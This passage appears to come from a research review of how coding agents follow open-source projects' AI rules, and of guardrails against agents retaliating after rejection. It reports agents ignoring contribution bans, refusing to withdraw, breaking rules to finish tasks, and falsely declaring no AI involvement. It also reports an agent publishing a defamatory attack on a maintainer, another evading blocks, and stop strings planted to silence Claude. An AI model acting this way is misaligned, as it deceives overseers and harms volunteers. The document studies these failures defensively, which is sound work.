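Including the exact rule in AGENTS.md raised Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rate from 37% to 77% and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 17% to 60%, while DeepSeek's stayed at around 20%. Quoting the rule barely affected verification. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in 4% of unaided runs and 8% of runs with the rule quoted, but it ran them every time after a message naming the omission. Yang and colleagues conclude that a reminder, a quoted rule or one round of feedback can lift compliance with these two kinds of rule to between 77% and 100%, but their table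 mostly supports this only for feedback.

Agents can also make false disclosures. DeepSeek and GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes signed their work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had taken part. Agent software could prevent false signatures by filling in the name of the model it is running. The falsely ticked box is more worrying for projects that rely on a declaration, because a maintainer who sees it has less reason to look closely.

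Agents followed bans least often. Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that agents never refused under any condition tested, but their table shows that GPT-5.5 refused in 1 of 30 runs after the reminder and in 3 of 30 with the ban quoted. When the researchers pointed out the ban afterwards and asked the agents to withdraw, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7 of 30 cases, DeepSeek in 4 of 27, GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30, and GPT-5.5 in none.

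These samples are small, so a result of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 11.6%, and the 0 out of 9 that three agents scored on handing off is compatible with a rate as high as 33.6%. An agent that refused one time in ten would still have about a 4% chance of contributing 30 times in a row. Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger models resist withdrawal more, partly because GPT-5.5 withdrew in none of its cases and GPT-5.3-Codex in two, but that difference could easily be chance.

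The test of refusal was also rather strict. A ban on AI contributions doesn't normally stop people from fixing a bug on their own machines, but the researchers counted the saved changes and written description as a submission. They gave credit only to agents that cited the policy as their reason for declining. An agent that finished the fix and assumed its operator would check the rules before sending it would have failed. The study also predates models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so its zero scores may not apply to the agents people run now.

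### Putting rules in files that agents load

Most projects with an AI policy put it in their contribution guidelines, which these agents rarely looked at. Hora and colleagues found an AI policy in 245 repositories, of which 228 had one in their contribution guidelines and only 34 had one in an agent instruction file. For *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular repositories in October and found that 26.3% had AGENTS.md or its Claude equivalent, CLAUDE.md. Most of those files cover code, building and testing. Even among the files with rules on pull request descriptions, fewer than 6% required disclosure of AI use.

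Until September 18, Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md, so projects needed a second file or a link to give it their rules. Rules also conflict between projects, so an agent that carries one project's habits into another can break the second project's rules. Among repositories with rules on commit messages, Zarzycki found that about twice as many forbid crediting the AI as require it.

Agents will find a rule if it is moved into AGENTS.md, but studies disagree about how often they then follow it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that four agents followed instructions in these files well, but that the files raised costs by more than 20% on average and did not significantly increase the number of tasks solved.

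Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, examined commits that agents had made in real projects and found lower compliance. They wrote scripts to check 2,053 individual instructions and found that agents complied with the average instruction 59.8% of the time. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. The evidence for each instruction is limited, since half of them applied to three commits or fewer, and a manual check found that about three in ten scripts tested the wrong thing. But the split between "always" and "never" persisted when the researchers kept only instructions with at least five relevant commits. A maintainer who sees an agent follow two rules therefore can't assume that it follows the rest.

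Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* by adding one rule to the instruction files for 86 coding tasks. The rule required a short marker comment in every Python function that the agent added or changed. Claude Opus 5 complied in 64% to 78% of sessions, depending on the rule's wording, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 17% to 72%. Two open models, running in different agent software, complied in at most 21% of sessions.

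Wording mattered more for Sonnet 5 than for Opus 5. A direct command worked best with Sonnet 5, and a version beginning "Never" did worst. A version beginning "If" did worse than a direct command in all three combinations of model and software where wording made a clear difference. Many disclosure rules are conditional because they apply only to people who used AI. In a file that only agents read, a project could drop the condition and write "Name the AI model that wrote this change." This is easy to try, but the evidence for it is limited because the researchers tested only one sentence in each style.

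Prohibitions do not seem especially hard for agents to follow when they can still finish the job. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 models on 256 rules across 60 coding tasks. Models broke 20.8% of the rules that forbade or limited something and 23.8% of those that required something. Every model did worse on rules that went against its usual habits, by about six percentage points on average. An AI model judged most of these results, and a different judge often disagreed with it, so the exact rates are uncertain. An agent can obey a rule against leaving temporary files behind and still deliver a complete fix, but it has nothing to deliver if it obeys a ban on AI contributions. This probably explains much of the difference between these results and the near-zero refusal rates.

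Disclosure is also rare in everyday work. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined eight scientific Python projects whose pull request templates all include a question about AI use. In the median project, 4.56% of pull requests from 2026 had a disclosure. Nobody knows how many of the other contributors used AI, and most were presumably people, so the figure is weak evidence about agents in particular, but it suggests that few contributors answer such a question when it appears in a template.

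### AutoGPT's automatic checks

AutoGPT's maintainers want agents to contribute, and they have worked harder than most to get agents to follow rules. Nicholas Tindle told GitHub in May that the project first wrote better contributor guidelines and a wiki, but these had no effect because agents did not read them. The maintainers then put instructions in CLAUDE.md files. When they found that Copilot and Codex ignored those files, they moved the text to AGENTS.md and had the CLAUDE.md files refer to it.

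They also wrote "skills", instruction files with a short description of when to use them. An agent reads the descriptions at the start and loads the full text when its task matches. AutoGPT's pull request template asks for a test plan, and when an agent goes to fill it in, the wording of that request triggers a skill for starting the program and trying out the change.

Other measures don't depend on the agent's cooperation. GitHub won't merge a pull request to AutoGPT until automated tests cover enough of the code. Agents that return a few minutes later and find their work blocked tend to load the testing instructions and write the missing tests. The block resembles the feedback message in Yang and colleagues' experiment, and it also works on rules that require an extra step.

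AutoGPT checks for a human by requiring a contributor licence agreement, which a person has to sign in a browser after logging in to GitHub. If nobody has signed after a week, the maintainers close the pull request. According to GitHub, agents are bad at signing these agreements, partly because most maintainers don't want an agent using a browser that is logged in to their account. But outside operators may be less cautious, and products such as Dots can sign in to websites with a password manager. A signature also shows only that someone was present at the time of signing.

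Tindle reported that pull requests now almost always work, and that their usual problem is a poor fit with the project's plans. He gave no before-and-after figures. He also warned that a bad AGENTS.md file is worse than none, since AutoGPT's maintainers had at first scattered so many of these files around the project that agents paid attention to the wrong ones.

This approach does little for a project that wants no agents at all, because a test can detect missing coverage but not whether a person took part. Yang and colleagues recommend that projects enforce bans outside the agent, for example with a bot that closes AI-written pull requests, but the bot would first have to identify them. A check that blocks merging also leaves the pull request in the queue, and a maintainer may still have to deal with it.

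### When the rule conflicts with the task

The most likely reason for the poor results on bans is that the agent has two conflicting instructions. Its operator has asked for a finished fix, while the instruction not to contribute comes from a file in somebody else's repository. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers reward coding agents for completing tasks and never for stopping. That pressure to finish explains both why agents refused to withdraw their work and why agents that had seen the ban before writing any code went ahead anyway. Yang and colleagues also argue that agents accept instructions that extend their work and resist ones that undo it, but this fits only the refusals to withdraw.

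Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested this conflict outside code hosting. In simulated organisations, they gave 12 open models office tasks that the models could complete only by breaking a rule, such as making a payment that still lacked a required signature. The models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the request, and in 32.2% when it appeared only in an internal document.

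The researchers then told the agents to keep going until the work was done, and sent them back to work whenever they stopped early. Violations rose to 8.5% for rules from the user and 43.6% for rules in documents. The agents had nearly always seen the rule before they broke it. In 87 of 98 sampled violations of document rules, they had first written the rule down in their reasoning, and they usually cited the user's goal as the justification for breaking it.

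A ban in a repository is much like those document rules, and some operators add the same kind of pressure. MJ Rathbun's personality file included an instruction not to stand down, and its operator told it to respond without asking. In the office tests with added pressure, gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7% of the document rules, but the best model, GLM 5.3, broke 1.0%, so developers can evidently build agents that stop at such rules. Lee and colleagues tested no commercial models, and their agents could not ask anyone for help, whereas an agent on a real project can usually message its operator.

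Agents may break a rule even when it is placed prominently in their instructions. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) put an environmental regulation in the main instructions of a simulated purchasing assistant. Suppliers that met it cost nearly twice as much as those that didn't. Compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across 12 models, and pressure from a manager or employee lowered it. Mentioning a small, unlikely fine reduced compliance with a firmly worded rule in seven of the 12 models, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 100% to 34%. Some models apparently treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule. Communities that threaten to ban repeat offenders should perhaps check whether the threat also reduces agents' compliance.

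Punishing agents after they break a rule may not stop them from doing it again. In a simulated society studied in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept breaking the rules. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and it treated each report against it as more conflict.

Some evidence suggests that agents don't always put the operator's request first. In a small pilot, Huang and colleagues gave nine older models contradictory instructions from different sources. The models followed project files as often as the operator's request, and followed both more often than the descriptions of tools and skills. But the pilot used only four artificial conflicts, and it doesn't show what happens when obeying the project means abandoning the whole task.

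Developers have not settled what agents should do in such cases. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that when a person asks ChatGPT to fetch a page, "robots.txt rules may not apply". *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a new file in which websites would set rules for agents, such as which buttons they must not click. The file would help agents designed to comply and let sites concentrate on detecting the others.

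Suppose Mara asks her agent to fix a bug and submit the fix, and the agent discovers that the project bans AI contributions. It should probably keep the fix on her machine instead of submitting it, and tell her why. She can use the fix herself, report the bug in her own words or ask the maintainers for an exception. If she tells the agent to submit anyway, it should still decline, because the maintainers decide what enters the project and she can't waive their rule.

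The main argument against this is that attackers can hide instructions in files an agent reads, so developers have good reason to make agents suspicious of text that doesn't come from their operators. Some newer models already appear to give such text little weight. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined to answer only 3.2% of unanswerable questions when the search tool signalled a refusal, compared with 17.3% when the prompt told them to decline.

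However, a ban only restricts what an agent does. If an attacker plants a fake ban and the agent obeys it, Mara loses some time and finds out when the agent reports back. Ignoring a real ban leaves volunteers to deal with the result, and Mara may lose her account. Agents can therefore be much readier to follow a stranger's request to stop than one to run a program or send a file.

### What a better test would look like

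Nobody seems to have run a comparable test of agents on Wikipedia or Reddit, where the evidence consists of individual cases such as TomWikiAssist, which edited without applying for bot approval. Even for code, the key experiment on bans used four models that developers have since replaced, and most combinations of agent and rule had 30 runs or fewer. Yang and colleagues plan repeated runs, which should help. If an agent contributed despite a ban in all of 30 runs, its true refusal rate could still plausibly be as high as 11.6%. If it did so in all of 300 runs, that upper limit would fall to about 1.2%.

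More runs in an isolated copy would still not show how agents respond when a maintainer rejects their work, which is what matters most to maintainers. A convincing test would give current models their own accounts and the kind of loose instructions that real operators write. The agents would submit pull requests to live projects whose maintainers had agreed to take part and were paid for their time. Some projects would ban agents and others would require disclosure. The maintainers would close some of the pull requests with a short explanation, as Shambaugh did. Over the following days, the researchers would record everything the agents tried to post on any site and block anything that attacked a person.

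## Whether any measure stops a dispute once it has begun

By the time the agent MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, he had already refused its code, which is what matplotlib's maintainers wanted their rules to achieve. After a refusal, an agent can look up the person who refused it, then draft and publish something about them. Other people or agents may pass the post on, and eventually somebody may correct it or take it down. According to Rathbun's own log, the agent went from pull request to published attack in about two hours, which gave volunteers very little time to notice anything.

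### Where each measure could act

The table lists what each kind of guardrail could do at each step, and marks where one was in force in the matplotlib and Wikipedia disputes. "Permission" here means a limit that software enforces, such as a login that can't publish. "Approval" means the operator reads a post before it goes out.

| Step | Ban | Disclosure | Volume limit | Permission | Approval | Traceable operator |
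|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Gives grounds to refuse; in force in both cases | Reveals the agent; both agents disclosed | Reduces repeat submissions | Could prevent the submission | Could prevent the submission | Lets reviewers talk to a person |
| Research | No effect | No effect | No effect | Could block some lookups | Impractical | May deter the operator |
| Drafting | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | May deter the operator |
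| Publishing | Covers only the community's own pages; in force on Wikipedia | No effect | Still allows one post | Could prevent it | Could prevent it; MJ Rathbun's operator waived it | May deter the operator |
| Spread | Covers only the community's own pages; in force on Wikipedia | Tells readers that a machine wrote it; MJ Rathbun's post did | Slows the agent's own reposts | Could stop the agent's own reposts | Could stop the agent's own reposts | May deter the operator |
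| Correction | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Gives the target someone to ask; missing at matplotlib |

Almost no measure restricts an agent's research into the person it is in a dispute with. MJ Rathbun needed only a couple of GitHub commands to fetch Shambaugh's public profile and list his public contributions. Agents also have good reasons to look up a reviewer, such as finding out what kind of change they usually accept, so blocking every lookup would make agents worse contributors. Drafting is even harder to restrict, but a draft does no damage until somebody publishes it.

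The main gap is that these measures don't stop an agent from publishing elsewhere. Both agents had blogs on GitHub that neither matplotlib's maintainers nor Wikipedia's editors could moderate. Blocking TomWikiAssist ended its contributions but not the dispute. Each time Wikipedia's editors closed one channel to it, it moved to another.

The sequence doesn't prove that the block provoked the posts, especially since the operator said he may have suggested them. HermeneuticMind, the other suspected agent that Wikipedia's editors blocked that month, stopped. Two accounts are too few to tell which reaction is typical.

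Disclosure had less effect than one might expect while the attack was spreading. MJ Rathbun's attack was openly about a maintainer turning away AI agents, so readers could tell that an AI agent had written it, but about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw still took the agent's side.

Sites for agents are also a plausible place for a grievance to grow. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) describes posts on an open social network for agents that portray human oversight as slow, inattentive or just for show. A small probe in the same study suggests that other agents can pick up dehumanising labels for people from such posts. The probe tracked only a few labels, though, and doesn't show that any agent went on to attack someone.

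### Trying to silence the agent itself

To silence TomWikiAssist, Wikipedia's editors used a text string that makes Claude models stop responding, and the string became part of the dispute. The Wikipedian reports that the agent, in its conduct complaint, called the string "targeted interference" with its ability to take part in a discussion.

Two commenters on The Shamblog said people had posted a string of this kind all over MJ Rathbun's GitHub pages. The agent kept submitting code. Its operator switched among several companies' models, and a string aimed at Claude would not have stopped the others.

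The strings may have made it harder for people to understand the case. When Shambaugh asked chatbots to research what had happened to him, they often ended the conversation. He thought their safety filters were reacting to a sensitive subject, but the commenters thought Claude had read one of the strings on the agent's pages.

### GitHub's rules and what GitHub did

GitHub hosted both blogs, so it could have removed both posts. It had prohibited bullying and harassment since at least 2016, when it introduced its community guidelines (GitHub, 2016). Those guidelines encourage project maintainers to moderate their own communities by locking conversations or blocking users. This works badly against a hostile blog, because the blog's maintainer is the attacker or the attacker's operator.

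GitHub's harassment policy bans "targeted personal attacks", but criticism of projects or topics of public interest does not necessarily count as harassment. In MJ Rathbun's post, the complaint about matplotlib's treatment of agents fits this exception. But the post also named Shambaugh in its title and attributed his decision to insecurity, which looks much more like a personal attack. GitHub's acceptable use policies also prohibit defamatory content, which could cover the post's invented details.

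TomWikiAssist's post is a harder case. In it, TomWikiAssist called the block fair but criticised how editors of a public encyclopedia had treated it. GitHub could reasonably have left the post up.

GitHub requires a human to be responsible for each machine account, which should have given it somebody to contact. Its present terms took effect on April 27, 2026, after both disputes, but this requirement is older. The terms count anyone who "directs the use of the Account" as a user, so they apply to an operator even if the agent did the typing. They also allow each person only one free machine account. But a real name is optional for a free account, so GitHub may have had only an email address for MJ Rathbun's operator.

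GitHub does not appear to have announced any action against either blog. Open Source For You's *GitHub Machine Accounts In Spotlight After AI Agent Shames Project Maintainer* reported that the attack on Shambaugh had been removed but did not say by whom. Shambaugh, who was following the case much more closely than Open Source For You, later wrote on The Shamblog that the post had stayed up after the agent's apology. GitHub's acceptable use policies let its staff choose whether to remove the post even if they decide that it broke the rules.

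GitHub helped clean up after the UK AI Security Institute's test in July, but that report was much easier to handle. The operator was a government body that wanted the material removed and had transcripts of what its agents had done. The material included malicious code, so GitHub's staff did not have to decide where criticism ends and a personal attack begins. A volunteer who reports a nasty blog post by an unknown agent has none of these advantages.

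### What human review protected

Reviewers refused the contribution in all three disputes, but that partly reflects how the cases came to light. A dispute over a rejection can arise only after a reviewer rejects something, and if a reviewer had accepted an agent's malicious code, it might have looked like any other merge.

AISI was cautious about its own case because the narrow escapes had depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". If careful reviewers each independently catch 95% of malicious changes, an agent that submits one to each of ten projects has about a 40% chance of getting at least one accepted. Invented supporters would raise that chance if they made reviewers even slightly less careful.

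A reviewer protects a project and its users but needs someone else's protection. When Shambaugh closed the pull request, he kept a fragile change out of matplotlib, and the agent attacked him for that decision. More careful reviewing would not have helped him. If anything, careful reviewers reject more work, which gives agents more occasions to retaliate.

The operator is usually the only person who can read a post before its target does. AISI, the operator in July, had a security team but still found out only after its agents had contacted strangers. By their own account, MJ Rathbun's operator did not read the attack beforehand, but they could still have limited the damage. They later uploaded a statement to the agent's blog, so they evidently had access to it and could probably have deleted the attack within minutes when the agent reported the angry reaction. Instead, they told the agent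 to act more professionally.

### What a targeted person can do

The quickest response is to lock the thread. NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* reports that matplotlib's maintainers did this after the dispute had gone viral. By then the agent had linked to its post in the thread, with the line "Judge the code, not the coder." Locking the pull request when they closed it would have prevented that comment, but it would also have stopped an honest contributor from asking for an explanation, which Shambaugh wanted people to do.

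The target can also publish a rebuttal. Shambaugh did so the same day, but he wrote on The Shamblog that he was "uniquely well-prepared" and that the "next thousand people won't be ready". He had experimented with Claude Code and followed the spread of OpenClaw, so he recognised that he was dealing with an agent and not an obsessive person who might come after him physically. He had already removed his personal information from data brokers' sites, frozen his credit reports and taken care over what he posted under his own name, and he had hours free to write.

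Most people would lack at least one of these. Someone who had never heard of OpenClaw might reasonably have thought a stalker wrote the post and been too frightened to answer it in public. Someone with an old, embarrassing forum account might have kept quiet for fear of what the agent would find next.

A reply can also give an agent more to argue with. Rathbun's list of next steps included checking whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down", and documenting future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights". However, the agent apologised after Shambaugh replied.

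A rebuttal now has to reach machines as well as people. Shambaugh worried that a future employer might ask ChatGPT about him and get the agent's version. He wrote his reply on the pull request mostly for other agents that might read it later. But a privacy setting on his blog blocked AI scrapers, and he explained in his second post on The Shamblog that he couldn't work out how to turn it off. He guessed that the block kept Ars Technica's AI tool from opening the page, and that the tool made up quotations instead.

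When Ars Technica retracted the story, it replaced the text with a notice that the story had not met the site's standards. Some readers took this to mean that the attack had not happened as Shambaugh described. He asked the site to restore the text and say exactly what had been wrong with it.

Removal, the obvious remedy, can destroy evidence. Shambaugh used the agent's GitHub activity data to show that it had worked around the clock, and he said in his next post that he had asked GitHub's staff not to delete the account. Anyone in his position should probably save copies of everything before reporting the agent. Removal also may not erase the accusations. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6870* reproduces his first post, including long extracts from the attack, though readers there also see his side.

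Finally, the target can look for the operator. Shambaugh wrote in his first post on The Shamblog that working out whose computer an agent runs on is impossible in practice, and that no company could switch off OpenClaw agents centrally. He appealed for the operator to come forward, and about six days after the attack somebody did. By then the international press had covered the story, and most targets could not create that much pressure.

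Finding an agent's operator doesn't guarantee a correction. When asked about TomWikiAssist, the agent he ran, Bryan Jacobs called its ban an overreaction.

One reader of Shambaugh's blog described a much worse situation, in which a stalker set 300 bots on her, loaded with her personal information and programmed to insult her. She said that she had deleted a social media page as a result, and that neither the police nor the websites had been much help. Nobody has verified her story, and a person was directing those bots. But a rebuttal would have done very little for her, because she was facing insults from hundreds of bots rather than one false story.

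### Nesbitt's draft standard

In May, Nesbitt (2026) wrote a rule against retaliation, partly as a joke. It appears in a largely satirical imitation of an Internet-Draft, the format engineers use to propose technical standards. One clause forbids agents to apologise more than twice in a review thread, and another directs them to check a maintainer's reply for sarcasm before treating it as permission.

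Clause 5.9 is more serious and cites Shambaugh's case. After a project declines its contribution, an agent must not research the maintainer responsible, describe the decision as discrimination, or publish material about that maintainer "on any channel". That wording covers blogs and Moltbook, where a project's own ban doesn't apply. The draft also forbids running extra accounts to put pressure on a maintainer, which an agent in AISI's test did two months later.

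The ban on publishing would be the easiest part to enforce. Agent software could keep a list of everyone who had closed one of the agent's contributions and hold any later post, on any site, that named one of them. The ban on research is much harder to enforce, because an agent may run the same search to attack a reviewer as to learn the reviewer's preferences. A person or a second model would have to judge whether a post describes a refusal as discrimination.

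Read literally, the clause would also stop an agent from reporting a maintainer who really had broken a code of conduct. That seems acceptable, because the operator could make the report in their own name, and moderators would then have someone to question about it.

Nesbitt acknowledges that a document like this can do little. Its duties fall on the operator whenever they can't bind the agent, "which is in all cases", and nobody can enforce them against an operator who can't be identified. The draft also depends on agents disclosing what they are. Nesbitt expects operators who allow that to behave decently anyway, so the draft constrains only contributors "who did not need constraining".

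That is slightly too pessimistic. MJ Rathbun did disclose that it was an agent, and if its operator's statement is true, the operator was careless and had no plan to hurt anyone. Clause 5.9 might have caught the attack if OpenClaw's developers had made it a default setting. The operator would probably never have read it as a standard. At the time of writing, Nesbitt knew of no agent that followed the draft, although several had "summarised it approvingly". The draft expired on November 22.

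### How often agents retaliate

Nobody seems to know whether any measure stops a dispute once it has begun. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* records the matplotlib case as a single entry, with "allegedly" in its title. The database relies on people submitting incidents, so it can document cases but can't show how often they happen. It will also miss cases whose targets have never heard of the database or don't realise that an agent wrote the post about them.

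On November 14, 2026, Matias (2026), who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked on Mastodon for examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation. He expected both deliberate and unintentional harassment to become more common, and asked whether anyone was collecting cases. As his example, he linked to Shambaugh's post from nine months earlier. His request suggests that he knew of no systematic collection, but it doesn't show that other cases are rare.

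Some research is closely related to this question. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) used artificial prompts to test how assistants reply when someone keeps insulting them. But an insult in a chat is quite different from a closed pull request, and the study evaluated only the replies, not what an agent might publish elsewhere. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) examines whether agents on a forum correct themselves when challenged, which is relevant only to the last step of a dispute.

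Researchers could use existing data to get a first estimate of how often a rejection is followed by an attack on the maintainer. Raskin and colleagues identified 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had flagged as AI slop. For each one that a maintainer rejected, researchers could search the contributor's comments and blog for posts about that maintainer over the following month. If they found no attacks after 1,700 rejections, the rate for contributions like these would probably be below about 0.2%. The search would miss attacks made under other names, and many of the contributors were presumably people working without agents, so the rate for autonomous agents could be higher.

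To learn which guardrails help, researchers would have to assign them at random. A good model is an experiment that Matias published in 2019, cited in *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* It covered 2,190 science discussions on Reddit. The community's rules appeared at the top of a random selection of them, so Matias could compare how newcomers behaved with and without the notice.

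An experiment on agents could start with a personality file like MJ Rathbun's. Each agent would submit a fix to a copy of a real project, and a reviewer would reject it. Some agents would have no other guardrail. Others would have one of the following:

- a written rule like Nesbitt's
- a login that can't publish outside the project
- a hold on any post that names a person
- an account that displays its operator's name

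The blogs and forums would be copies too, so that no attack reached the public.

The researchers should record each step separately: whether the agent looked up the reviewer, drafted an attack, tried to publish it, tried another site after a block, and took the post down when asked. If they counted only published attacks, they couldn't tell a guardrail that made agents less hostile from one that only blocked the command to publish.

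Researchers should also vary the reason reviewers give for the rejection. Some reviewers would say that the task was for humans, and others that the change was too fragile to be worth merging. One of Shambaugh's readers thought a technical reason would have avoided the dispute, and this comparison would test that.

The study might need to be large. If 2% of rejected agents without a guardrail attacked someone, researchers would need about 2,300 rejections in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a measure that halved the rate. If 20% did, about 200 per group would be enough. Simulations could produce that many rejections fairly easily, but models often identify simulations as possible tests, so researchers would still need a smaller trial on live projects to check that agents behave the same way there.
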